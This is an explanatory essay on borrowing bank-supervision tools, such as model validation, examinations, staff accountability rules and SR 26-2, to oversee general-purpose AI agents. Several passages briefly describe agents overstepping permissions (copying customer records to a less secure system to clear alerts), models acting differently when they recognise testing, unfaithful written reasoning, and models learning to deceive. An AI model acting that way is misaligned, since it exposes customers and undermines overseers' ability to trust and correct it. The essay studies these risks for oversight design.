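# Bank supervision tools and how far they work for general-purpose AI agents

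## What bank supervisors do and what an AI agent is

Prudential supervision is a government's continuing oversight of whether a financial firm operates safely and could survive losses. It is separate from writing financial rules and from policing how firms treat their customers. Most of it concerns banks. Supervisors check the models that banks use to make decisions, inspect banks from the inside, make owners put up money against losses, and plan for failures. Since 2024, a senior central banker and several researchers have suggested that governments borrow from this practice to oversee artificial intelligence. General-purpose AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps and can do a very wide range of computer work, are a hard case for this approach.

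### Why governments supervise banks

A bank lends out money that mostly belongs to other people. Suppose a bank has $100 of loans, funded with $5 from its owners and $95 from its depositors. If risky loans pay off, the owners keep the gain. If they lose $20, the owners lose their $5 and someone else has to cover the other $15. *Bank Supervision* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2020), a review of the research for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, treats it as a central idea in the economics of bank regulation that owners and managers take more risk than society would choose because they do not bear the full cost of a failure.

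Depositors are badly placed to watch a bank and leave when it grows reckless, because its main assets are loans to borrowers whose finances only the bank has examined. Failures also spread. Other banks may have lent to the one that fails, and a bank in trouble sells assets in a hurry, which pushes down prices and causes losses at every bank that holds similar assets. The public then pays, through deposit insurance or a rescue, and the expectation of that help gives everyone less reason to be careful. Hirtle and Kovner point out that deposit insurance cannot fully explain why banks are supervised, since federal supervision in the United States is older than the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, created in 1933.

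People who deal with an AI agent cannot inspect the model behind it, just as depositors cannot inspect their bank. A fault in one widely used model can also appear at many firms at once. But no government protects an agent's users as it protects depositors, so the part of the case for bank supervision that rests on the public safety net has no obvious AI counterpart.

### Private information and discretion

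Regulation means writing the rules on who may own a bank, what business it may do, and how much capital it must hold. Agencies publish these rules and take public comments on them. Supervision is mostly confidential and includes more than checking that banks follow the rules. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, describes it as monitoring firms for "unsafe or unsound practices" and making sure the firms correct them.

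Day to day, supervisors read a bank's internal reports, question its auditors, risk managers and directors, and check samples of transactions against the bank's own procedures. In the United States, they rate the bank using a system called CAMELS, after its six parts (capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk). The overall grade reflects the examiners' judgment and is not an average of the six. When supervisors find a weakness, they can send the bank a confidential notice, called a "matter requiring attention", with the steps it must take. A bank that ignores the notice risks a public enforcement action, a fine or a limit on its growth.

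Hirtle and Kovner explain why published rules are not enough, using a 2016 model by the economists Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend that separates hard information from soft. Anyone with a bank's accounts can verify hard information, such as its capital ratio, and a rule can refer to it. Soft information, such as the quality of the bank's risk management, takes effort to find and judgment to assess. It is of little use to an official who can only apply a fixed rule, so supervisors also need discretion over how to act on what they learn. That discretion is most useful when nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong.

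The evidence that supervision works is fairly good. Simply comparing banks that receive more supervision with those that receive less would mislead, because troubled banks attract more of it. Researchers therefore look for banks that receive more attention for reasons unrelated to their health, such as a short distance to the supervisor's office or a size threshold that triggers extra reviews. In Liberty Street Economics' *Can I Speak to Your Supervisor?* (2024), Hirtle and Kovner report that nearly all such studies find less risk-taking at the more closely supervised banks, usually with no loss of profit. The results conflict on whether those banks also lend less. They add that the findings hold for the amount of supervision banks had at the time, and that a large increase might well have drawbacks.

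None of this prevents every failure, as the runs on several American banks in March 2023 showed. The Basel Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), the minimum standard for supervisors worldwide, states that supervision cannot and should not guarantee that banks will not fail. An equivalent for AI should also be judged by whether it lowers the risk without imposing too great a burden. That would be harder to judge for AI. Loan losses and volatile income show up in a bank's accounts, but the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* concedes that there is no agreed way to measure how safe the most advanced AI models are.

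### One bank and the whole system

Microprudential supervision aims to keep individual firms safe, while macroprudential supervision aims to keep the whole system of firms safe. Claudio Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, compared a country's banks to the securities in an investor's portfolio. A microprudential supervisor looks at the worst losses each security could suffer and sets controls one security at a time. A macroprudential supervisor starts from the worst loss the whole portfolio can bear, then sets controls on each bank according to how much it adds to that loss. Correlation between banks therefore matters a great deal to a macroprudential supervisor. Ten banks may each look sound, but if they all hold the same kind of property loan, a fall in property prices hurts all ten.

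Borio's two approaches also differ on where risk comes from. The microprudential approach treats risk as something that happens to a bank, while the macroprudential approach holds that banks partly create it through their combined actions. A bank that tightens its lending and sells assets in a bad year is being prudent, but if every bank does so, prices fall further and each may end up worse off. *Macroprudential frameworks*, a 2014 speech from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, compares purely microprudential standards to a speed limit that is the same for trucks and cars, regardless of traffic.

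Supervisors use six main tools towards these aims:

- Model validation is the checking of a model's design, results and continuing performance by people able to challenge its makers. American banks long followed guidance known as SR 11-7, which SR 26-2 has now replaced.
- An examination is a supervisor's own inquiry into a firm, using non-public documents, data and interviews.
- A capital requirement is a minimum share of a firm's funding that must come from its owners, so that losses fall on them first. Riskier assets carry a higher risk weight and so require more capital.
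- A living will, or resolution plan, is a firm's plan for failing without a public rescue or wide disruption. Supervisors review it while the firm is still healthy.
- A stress test is an estimate of the losses a firm would make, and the capital it would have left, in a severe scenario such as a deep recession.
- Designation as systemically important singles out firms whose failure would threaten the wider system and places them under stricter requirements.

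### A general-purpose AI agent

An AI agent consists of a model and software that lets the model act. The model receives a goal and proposes a step, such as searching a database. The software carries out the step and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. This repeats until the task is finished or someone stops it. An agent is general-purpose if its makers did not build it for a single task and it can use tools such as a browser, program code or a payment account.

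Banks already use agents to investigate financial crime. The law requires banks to look for money laundering, so they run software that flags suspicious payments, and an investigator then has to find out what explains each one. In May 2026, FIS, a company that sells technology to banks, announced an agent for this work that runs on Anthropic's AI model Claude (FIS, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *FIS and Anthropic Collaborate to Enable Agent-First Banks*, the agent gathers evidence from across the bank's core systems, compares the activity with known patterns of laundering, and passes the riskiest cases to human investigators. The first users FIS named were BMO and Amalgamated Bank.

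FIS promises to shorten an investigation from hours to minutes. The Omaha bank FNBO reports a smaller gain, saying its own agents halve research time (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Both companies have an interest in the figures they give. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) advises readers to be skeptical of such claims because the industry has no clear definition of AI adoption and no agreed way to measure the return on it.

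As announced, the FIS agent has one job, but the model underneath it is not limited to that job. FIS plans to move on to credit decisions, retaining deposits, signing up customers and preventing fraud. If a bank also gave its anti-money-laundering agent an email account, a place to run code and a company card, the agent could write to a customer for missing documents, program its own search of the payment records and buy a report on a shell company. The bank would only have to change the agent's permissions, without retraining the model.

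An agent with more permissions has more ways to act unexpectedly. In *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, Galletti (2026) warns that an agent can take an unexpected action while pursuing exactly the goal its owner set, and so create a weakness that staff may not notice at the time. For instance, an agent told to clear a backlog of alerts might copy customer records to a faster but less secure system. The problem grows if it keeps working there. Agents also deal with banks on behalf of customers. In *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026), two industry leaders say that banks did not build their fraud and identity checks for software that acts as the customer.

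AI systems can be agents to different degrees. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests judging the degree by the tools a system can use, how long it can keep working towards a goal, and how far it can reach across networks. By those criteria, the FIS product ranks towards the lower end, since it reads records and leaves the decision to a person. The imagined version with email, code and a card ranks a good deal higher.

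### The bank and the developer

In this example, Anthropic is the developer, the company that trains the underlying model. FIS builds the product on that model, and the bank is the deployer, the company that uses the agent. *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a September 2026 speech by Pablo Hernández de Cos, divides the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models (the large models on which others build) and the applications that reach users. A bank normally deals directly only with the last layer.

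A government could therefore supervise the regulated firm that uses agents, such as a bank, the developer that trains them, or both. The tools face different obstacles in each case. Supervisors already have legal powers over the bank, and the Basel Committee expects them to be able to review outside suppliers that support a bank's critical operations. But because the bank did not train the model, it may be unable to tell an examiner how the model was trained, and it cannot repair a fault in the model itself.

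The developer has the training records and can change the model, but it has no supervisor, and a legislature would have to create a supervisor's powers. The aim of supervision would also need rethinking. A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, and several of the tools exist to measure or delay that failure. But a developer's model can do serious harm to others while the developer is still solvent.

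Supervising banks alone would also leave out most of what agents do, because the same model may be used in a hospital, a law firm or the developer's own laboratory. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating large developers as companies, as American law does with insurers and financial firms, because rules for particular models or uses may miss the most worrying risks.

### Who proposed borrowing from finance

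Much of the public discussion goes back to an interview that Hernández de Cos gave in January 2024. He was then governor of the Bank of Spain and chair of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards. The Financial Times (2024) reported that he wanted world leaders to use financial regulation as a blueprint for handling AI. His own words were more cautious and concerned cooperation between countries. He called the degree of coordination on financial stability remarkable and said that "perhaps we can to a certain extent leverage from this experience" (Prakash, 2024, *AI's impact and lack of coordinated regulation*). He wanted to borrow the practice of agreeing on standards internationally and having national authorities apply them. He did not propose capital requirements or living wills for AI companies, and he told the Financial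 Times that international agreements were becoming harder to reach.

His later speeches cover other topics. Three months after the interview, in *Managing AI in banking*, Hernández de Cos (2024) discussed the AI that banks themselves use, which he thought could amplify a future banking crisis. By September 2026 he was running the Bank for International Settlements, and his worries about financial stability were cyberattacks and an AI investment boom increasingly financed by debt.

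Objections came quickly. Suneet Muru, an analyst quoted in Retail Banker International, feared a "square peg" in a round hole, because financial regulators had been protecting the system from shocks such as the pandemic, while AI regulators have to keep a largely beneficial technology safe. That contrast seems overdrawn, since banks are useful too and supervisors want them to keep lending. Luke Budka, an AI director at a consultancy, made the better objection that hundreds of thousands of language models already run on personal computers, beyond the reach of anything like a banking licence. This is a reason not to supervise every model, but a much weaker reason not to supervise the few companies that train the most powerful ones.

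The proposals that followed concern those companies. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes overseeing them as supervisors do, with access to private information and discretion to act on it. But his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* builds on his work and proposes permanent teams like those that financial supervisors assign to a single large firm.

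Mehta borrows more from bank supervision. He wants to adapt the sliding scale in Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, on which greater risk automatically requires a larger buffer. His buffers would consist of testing and restrictions instead of money, and he would apply them first to the systems that developers use internally, which are often more capable than anything on sale. In his view, existing AI safety policies are nearly all microprudential, because each covers a single model or release. A trick that defeats the safeguards of one company's agent may work on similar agents at other companies before any single company has finished its review. Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary pilot, because neither of the two American agencies he has in mind has the authority to make developers report.

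## Generality and opacity as obstacles to supervision

Bank supervision tools are harder to apply to AI agents because agents can do tasks that nobody listed in advance, and because nobody can read an agent's reasons from its workings. These two features do not rule the tools out entirely, mainly because banks already employ people, who have both. But agents differ from people in ways that weaken several of the controls banks place on their staff.

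### Generality

Generality is the range of tasks an agent can do, including tasks nobody intended or listed. It comes from the underlying model, which developers train on very broad data and others can adapt to many uses. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for regulating the most capable of these models in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They deliberately left out narrow models, even dangerous ones. A model built to find toxic chemicals could do great harm, but its makers can foresee that harm and lawmakers can write a rule for it. In a general model, dangerous abilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed.

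Generality makes it hard to know what to check, whereas complexity and scale make checking more work. The software a bank uses to price derivatives may run to millions of lines, but it has a single purpose, and a validator can compare its prices with market prices. A credit-scoring model may rate ten million applicants, but it does the same task each time.

### Opacity

A model is opaque when nobody can tell from its internal workings why it acts as it does or what it will do next. Engineers can trace the behavior of ordinary software to particular lines of code. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), points out in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* that nobody can trace the actions of today's AI models to particular training data or weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

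Secrecy is a different problem from opacity, because a supervisor with a legal right to documents can make a firm hand over information it withholds. An examiner could find the file on a failed safety test that a developer had hidden, but could copy every weight in the model and still not learn why an agent froze a particular customer's account. Much of what outsiders do not know about AI developers is secret rather than opaque, such as how they trained a model, what their tests found and who approved its release. Access rights would therefore be worth having even if models stayed as opaque as they are now.

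Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and reviewers can read it. Nadella calls access to this text non-negotiable but says it is not enough, because nobody yet knows how to make it consistently reflect the model's actual reasoning.

Supervision is hardest when a system is both general and opaque. A fraud-detection model may be opaque, but it has one task, so a bank can compare its alerts with the frauds that later come to light. A spreadsheet program is general, but anyone can read the formula behind a result. A supervisor cannot test a general-purpose agent on every task, and cannot read its mechanism to predict what it would do on the untested ones.

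### The argument that the tools must fail

Supervisory tools work only under certain conditions. Between them, the six tools rely on five:

- **A stated purpose.** A validator judges a model against the job its users have for it.
- **A measurable exposure.** Capital requirements and stress tests need an estimate of how much a bank could lose.
- **An inspectable mechanism.** Validators and examiners want to see how a bank or a model reaches its decisions, so that they can judge whether the method will hold up in new conditions.
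- **Time to react.** A supervisor's warning helps only if trouble builds slowly enough for the bank to act on it.
- **A fallback.** A living will assumes that customers can move elsewhere, or that someone can keep the essential services running, when the firm fails.

Skeptics argue that an agent able to do almost anything has no stated purpose to validate it against and no obvious limit on the harm it could cause. Because the agent is also opaque, nobody can inspect how it works. They conclude that any tool that relies on a stated purpose, a limit on harm or an inspectable mechanism must fail.

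The claim about purpose is true of the model but often false of the agent built on it. Claude has no single purpose, but FIS gave its agent the job of investigating suspicious payments, and a bank can check how well it does that job. The bank must also make sure that the agent does nothing else, which becomes harder with every tool the agent is given. A deployer that keeps permissions tight therefore has a much clearer purpose to test against than the developer, which sells one model for thousands of uses and has almost none.

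Exposure is also partly measurable. A bank can lose no more on a loan than the borrower owes, and it can cap an agent's payments with a spending limit. No similar cap exists for losses from an email that discloses customer records, or from a faulty program the agent leaves running. A supervisor could add up the exposures that have limits, but the total would leave out some of the worst cases.

Several supervision tools work even when no one understands how an agent reaches its decisions. A capital buffer, for example, absorbs losses whether or not anyone knows why the loans went bad. Opacity does weaken validation and any examination that depends on knowing why a model made a decision. In those cases, supervisors can monitor what the agent does instead. However, past behavior is a good guide only if the agent acts the same way in use as it did in testing, and some models can recognize when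 they are being tested.

The skeptic's argument leaves out speed and fallbacks, which may matter just as much. A narrow, fully readable trading program can lose a fortune in minutes, so speed is a danger in itself. In *The Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Sheldon Mills (2026) warns that faults in connected agents could reach many firms and large numbers of consumers before anyone detects them. AI has no equivalent of a lender of last resort, so a bank has a fallback only if it has kept people who can do the agent's work or has a second supplier ready.

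Generality and opacity are a strong objection to any tool that has to certify a whole model as safe for every use, but a weak objection to tools that only limit what one agent can do or lose.

### Banks already supervise opaque, general agents

Bank employees, like general-purpose AI agents, are general and opaque. An investigator in the financial-crime team can send an email, write a program, buy a report, leak a customer list or take a bribe. Her job description does not list everything she might do, and no examiner can inspect her brain to learn her reasons. Banks still employ her because they have controls that work without a complete list of her possible actions or direct access to her reasoning.

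Before hiring an employee, a bank checks that she is honest and competent, or "fit and proper" in the language of British regulation. Limits on her authority stop her from approving payments above a set amount. Segregation of duties means that whoever proposes a payment cannot also approve it, so theft requires two dishonest people. If something goes wrong, she and her managers are personally accountable.

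After the financial crisis, the United Kingdom built a system around these ideas, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament passed the law behind it in 2013, and it took effect for banks in 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out its side of the system in *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026). A bank must have different people as chief executive, chief finance officer and chair, and regulators approve each one in advance. The system also covers other senior functions where a bank has them, including a chief operations function that covers technology.

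Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can ask whether that manager took "reasonable steps" to prevent it. Two people who share a function are each accountable for all of it, so neither can shift the blame to the other. The PRA expects to approve only humans for these posts, which would exclude AI agents.

A bank must itself certify every year that less senior staff who could seriously harm the firm or its customers are fit and proper. The Bank of England says minimum conduct rules cover every category of staff in the regime.

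Nadella's October 2026 essay applies the same thinking to AI. He wants companies to treat advanced models as "insider risks", security teams' term for staff who could do damage from within. Even a well-meaning insider can make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, so a model need not be malicious to be a risk. Companies already know how to manage powerful insiders by verifying their identity, restricting their access and recording what they do.

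One proposal is to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A developer may supply the model, but the company that uses it decides what the model can access and enforces that decision with software outside the model. No model should be the only check on its own work, and an authorized person should always be able to stop the model mid-task.

Nadella repeated the idea to an audience at Commonwealth Bank in Sydney the following month. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, develops the comparison with hiring. A bank does not let an analyst sign for the treasury account just because they are brilliant, since it judges ability and grants authority separately. Neely thinks most companies that deploy AI make both decisions at once, with a single click.

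### Where agents differ from staff

The comparison shows that an agent can be general and opaque and still be supervised. But some of the same controls will probably work less well on software, for three reasons.

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a checker misses one bad payment in twenty. If a second checker has the same miss rate but makes mistakes independently, the pair misses only one in four hundred. If the second checker is a copy with the same blind spot, the pair still misses one in twenty. These are extreme cases, since human colleagues are never fully independent and copies with different instructions will not behave identically. But an attacker who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all of them, whereas someone offering bribes has to corrupt employees one at a time. Mills sees a similar danger across firms, where banks that use similar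 models to approve loans could all withdraw from the same group of customers at once.

Punishment, such as a regulator's fine or ban, does not deter a model as it deters a person. An employee who steals may lose her salary, her career and perhaps her liberty. A developer can retrain or withdraw a faulty model, and penalties during training do shape its later behavior, but these are ways of repairing a product.

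Regulators can still punish the manager responsible. Mills argues that personal accountability could stop firms in a race to adopt AI from treating fines as a cost of doing business. But a manager can answer for an agent only with some real control over it. The review describes five roles a person can have:

| Role of the person | What the AI does | How the Senior Managers Regime holds up |
|---|---|---|
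| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well if the person truly challenges the AI |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorize | Oversight becomes harder |
| Observer | Acts within set limits while the person monitors | Real human control is hard to demonstrate |

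Mills attributes the strain in the last two roles partly to opacity and partly to models whose behavior drifts over time. He adds that future models may be easier to understand, and that better checks could help managers meet their duty.

Senior managers can be fairly sure they will be blamed if an AI agent goes wrong, but for now it is unclear what would count as the reasonable steps their duty requires. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that responsibility for AI agents stays with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). The lawyer quoted in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) complained that the regulator's findings on good practice in AI do little to clarify what it expects.

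Agents also act faster than people can review them. If an agent closes 300 alerts an hour and a person needs ten minutes to check one, the bank needs 50 reviewers to keep up. It could hire them or slow the agent down, but either choice would lose much of the saving from using the agent. If it checks only a sample, some errors will go uncorrected until they have done harm. The problem is worse when the agent's actions are hard to reverse. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that the FCA worries most about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest at speed and scale.

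A bank could use a second AI system as the reviewer. Nadella accepts that models can usefully test one another, but warns that a company may end up with "nested black boxes", in which one opaque model monitors another. Supervisors may face the same problem. The FCA plans to automate more of its own supervisory work to intervene sooner, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*.

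### Which staff controls still work

Limits on an agent's authority work best because they don't depend on understanding the model or on the agent fearing punishment, and software can enforce them as fast as the agent acts. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA has also called for clear limits on agents to protect consumers. A bank has to set the limits for all copies of an agent together, since a cap of $500 each would let a thousand copies spend $500,000. It also has to restrict email, code and access to data, which a spending cap doesn't cover.

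Identity checks and activity records also work for general-purpose agents, provided the agent cannot alter the records. A bank can use them to find out afterwards which agent did what, even when nobody can tell why.

Segregation of duties works if the checker is a person, a fixed rule or a different model. A different model is the weakest of the three, because models from separate companies may have learned from similar data. Personal accountability still works for the people in charge, but less well as they move from making decisions to monitoring decisions.

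Fit-and-proper checks transfer worst to AI agents. A bank can learn something about a job candidate from references and a work history because character usually changes slowly. But a developer can replace a model overnight, and good conduct in one task may be weak evidence of good conduct in another. According to the blog Burning Cost (2026), Mills observed when he launched his review that existing rules assume models change rarely and behave predictably.

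An annual certificate for AI agents would copy the part of the UK's regime for financial staff that British firms value least. In the consultation behind the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), several respondents called the annual staff certificate a formality, and large firms said they carried out thousands of assessments a year with no clear benefit. Those firms would save money if it were abolished, and a small minority of respondents thought the certificates supported a culture of accountability. The government still intends to take the certification rules out of legislation and let regulators design a replacement.

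### Regulating the company instead of the model

The company that uses an agent applies all these controls. They do much less to control the developer, whose model goes to customers it may never meet for purposes it did not foresee. The Carnegie proposal to regulate large developers as companies is meant to address that problem. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) arrive at it after considering two alternatives that they think fail because the models are so general.

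A law can apply to particular uses of AI. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments wherever AI had a material effect on someone's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it could have applied to a small business that posted a job on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. The bill would also have missed some of the most serious risks, such as a model learning during training to deceive people, which its users can hardly detect, let alone fix.

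A law can instead apply to models above a technical threshold, but the amount of computing used in training has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and $100 million of computing to train. That same month, OpenAI released its first models that worked through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

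Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research and development in the past year, or plans to in the current one. A developer might try to split its spending among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold, but banking law already has tests for companies under common control. The requirements could range from regular disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor some form of disclosure and take no position on the rest.

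The comparison with banks is based on how quickly a product can become dangerous. A drug that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of what its maker does next, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Proponents of the comparison think the same is true of AI systems that a developer runs and changes continually. Some risks also lie outside any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or someone might combine a highly capable agent with a weaker model that can provide information about biological weapons.

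Bank-style supervision handles generality fairly well. A supervisor can ask how the developer looks for unexpected abilities, who can stop a release and whether anyone has ever done so, without having a list of everything the model might do. The supervisor also does not have to decide when an updated model counts as new, because the developer would report at regular intervals on everything it trains, stores or deploys.

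Ball and Ramakrishnan's scheme does not deal with opacity. They acknowledge that detecting new capabilities and measuring their risks would remain difficult under it. A developer could have honest managers and careful procedures and still misunderstand its own model. Without an agreed measure of safety, its supervisor might not notice.

They also say they have no very good answer for dangerous models made by smaller companies. As dangerous abilities spread, governments might want strict controls on who may possess a model. Such controls would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation.

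The spending threshold would exclude most companies that use agents, so a bank's customers would still depend on the bank's own supervisor. That supervisor's powers are also limited, because British financial regulation applies to listed activities, such as giving personal investment advice. Mills warns that a general-purpose AI tool can influence people's financial decisions without clearly carrying out any of these activities. About 26% of people in the review's consumer research trusted tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, and few knew that they would have no formal route to compensation. Under an entity-based law, a supervisor could oversee how a developer trains such a tool, but the tool's advice could still fall outside any financial regulator's powers.

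## Model validation in bank guidance, from SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

American regulators' guidance on model validation does not cover AI agents, although validation is the bank supervision tool that sounds most like testing them. From 2011 to 2026 that guidance was SR 11-7, which large banks followed in governing their models for lending, capital and fraud detection. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance is less demanding and excludes both generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and agentic AI, which also takes actions. The agencies' examiners still question banks about agents, and since November 2026 the OCC's examiners have had a separate framework to help them.

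### Why regulators wrote SR 11-7

By 2011 banks relied on models for most financial decisions, including whom to lend to, what a security was worth and how much capital to hold. The OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), which the Fed numbered SR 11-7, notes that banks had begun to model more complex products and to measure risk across the whole firm, partly because new capital rules encouraged it. Earlier guidance had concentrated on validation, but the Fed and the OCC now wanted banks to manage a model from its design onwards.

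SR 11-7 identified two main sources of model risk. A model can contain errors, such as a bad assumption or poor data. A bank can also misuse a sound model, either by deliberately applying it to a new product or by not noticing that markets and customers have changed. Misuse is a particular danger with general-purpose agents because a bank can easily move them to new tasks.

Under SR 11-7, a model's developers began with a clear statement of its purpose. They tested it on ordinary and extreme inputs and documented it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. The bank kept an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired. Its directors were to make sure model risk stayed within the level they were willing to accept, and its internal auditors checked whether its management of model risk worked as a whole.

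### The three parts of validation

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the cover letter to SR 11-7, describes validation as verifying that models perform as expected, "in line with their design objectives and business uses". Validation has three parts. To illustrate them, suppose a bank has a model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year.

To assess **conceptual soundness**, validators examine the model's design. They ask why the developers chose the model's variables, whether the data represent the bank's own borrowers, and whether the method agrees with published research and good industry practice. If the model treats a recent change of address as a sign of risk, someone should be able to produce evidence for that.

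**Outcomes analysis** compares the model's output with what happened. One form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model gave each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would usually move that total by only about 14 in either direction, so 350 defaults would be strong evidence against the model. But a recession makes many people default together, and validators have to decide how much of the gap it explains. The bank sets thresholds in advance, and when results keep falling outside them, it should adjust the model, recalibrate it or build a new one.

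**Ongoing monitoring** lasts as long as the bank uses the model. Staff check that the bank has installed the model correctly and uses it as intended, and that changes in products, customers or markets have not made it unsuitable. They may also compare its estimates with those of another model. If the bank starts using a consumer model for small businesses, they have to verify that it is valid for that use.

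SR 11-7 asked banks to review each model at least once a year. If validators could not fully validate a model, for instance because they had too little data, senior managers had to know about the gap and compensate for it, perhaps by restricting the model's use or relying on a second model. That provision is a useful precedent for AI agents because banks could still use such a model as long as they limited the consequences.

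### Effective challenge

SR 11-7's guiding principle is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. The OCC text lists three conditions for it: incentives, competence and influence. Challengers have stronger incentives when they work separately from the developers and their pay does not depend on approving the model. They need enough competence to follow the mathematics they are criticizing, and enough influence that managers cannot ignore a correct objection.

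A model's users are poor substitutes for independent challengers. The OCC text warns that they tend to question results that hurt them and let favorable errors pass. A lending team paid by volume will soon complain if a model rejects good customers, but it has little reason to report that the model approves too many bad ones. The same bias could affect a team whose AI agent clears its backlog by closing alerts too easily.

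### What changed in SR 26-2

The agencies kept the three parts of validation and the idea of effective challenge, but nearly all of their changes give banks more freedom. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
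|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, with less detail expected where models matter less | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Banks should make their policies consistent with supervisory expectations | Non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism" |
| Definition of a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Much the same, but the method must be complex |
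| Materiality | How much models affect the bank's decisions and financial condition | Exposure and purpose together |
| Validators | Generally staff who did not build or use the model and have no stake in the result | The rigor of the review counts for more than the bank's organization chart |
| Timing of reviews | At least once a year | Whatever suits the model |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | Keeping one is "common industry practice" |
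| Directors | Should keep model risk within their tolerance | No duties mentioned |
| Vendor models | Banks validate them like their own | Banks still validate them, though vendors may withhold code and data |

The agencies reason that banks below the $30 billion threshold can usually manage with internal controls suited to their size, but add that the guidance may be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models or unusual activities. Size is a poor guide to risk from AI, because a bank with $5 billion in assets can rent the same language model as a bank a hundred times larger and may have fewer people able to scrutinize it.

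The clause on supervisory criticism probably matters more. An examiner who finds that a bank never validated a lending model can no longer criticize the bank just for departing from the guidance. The examiner would have to show that the bank broke a law or that its neglect was an unsafe or unsound practice, which takes more evidence and may be possible only after losses have begun. Effective challenge inside the bank could also weaken, because a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn that examiners will cite the bank for ignoring the guidance.

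SR 26-2 defines materiality more explicitly than SR 11-7 did, as a combination of a model's exposure and its purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's decisions, which the bank can often measure, for example by the size of the loan portfolio involved. Purpose is a judgment about what the model is for. A model that prices a $20 billion mortgage book is material because of its exposure. A model that screens payments against sanctions lists may affect few assets directly, but the agencies generally treat models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements as higher-risk. A bank may do little more with an immaterial model than record it and watch for changes. To judge a model's overall risk, the bank also considers the model's complexity, its assumptions and the quality of its data.

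SR 26-2's new definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that use theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theories. In a bank's anti-money-laundering department, the definition would cover a statistical model that scores payments for suspicion, but not a rule that flags every cash deposit above a set amount. It also would not cover an AI agent that investigates the resulting alerts, like the one FIS announced. The agencies also withdrew SR 21-8, a 2021 statement on how to apply model risk management to anti-money-laundering software.

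When it is impractical to examine the theory behind a model, SR 26-2 lets validators assess conceptual soundness by comparing the model with others or by using interpretability measures, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. The guidance still covers machine-learning models that neither generate content nor take actions. Many of these are opaque, so opacity alone cannot explain why the agencies excluded agents.

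If the guidance applied to agents, the passage on vendors would be the hardest for a bank to satisfy. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* includes in sound practice understanding a vendor model's design, development data and performance, and documenting any changes the bank makes to it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell calls these expectations "streamlined" compared with 2011. But a bank that buys an agent from FIS would be asking about a product built on Anthropic's model, and FIS may not know what data Anthropic used to train it.

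A separate document may settle what banks must find out about such suppliers. In September, the three agencies and the credit union regulator asked for comment on how banks should manage outside companies in general (Federal Reserve, *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November, they gave respondents more time (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

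### The footnote on generative and agentic AI

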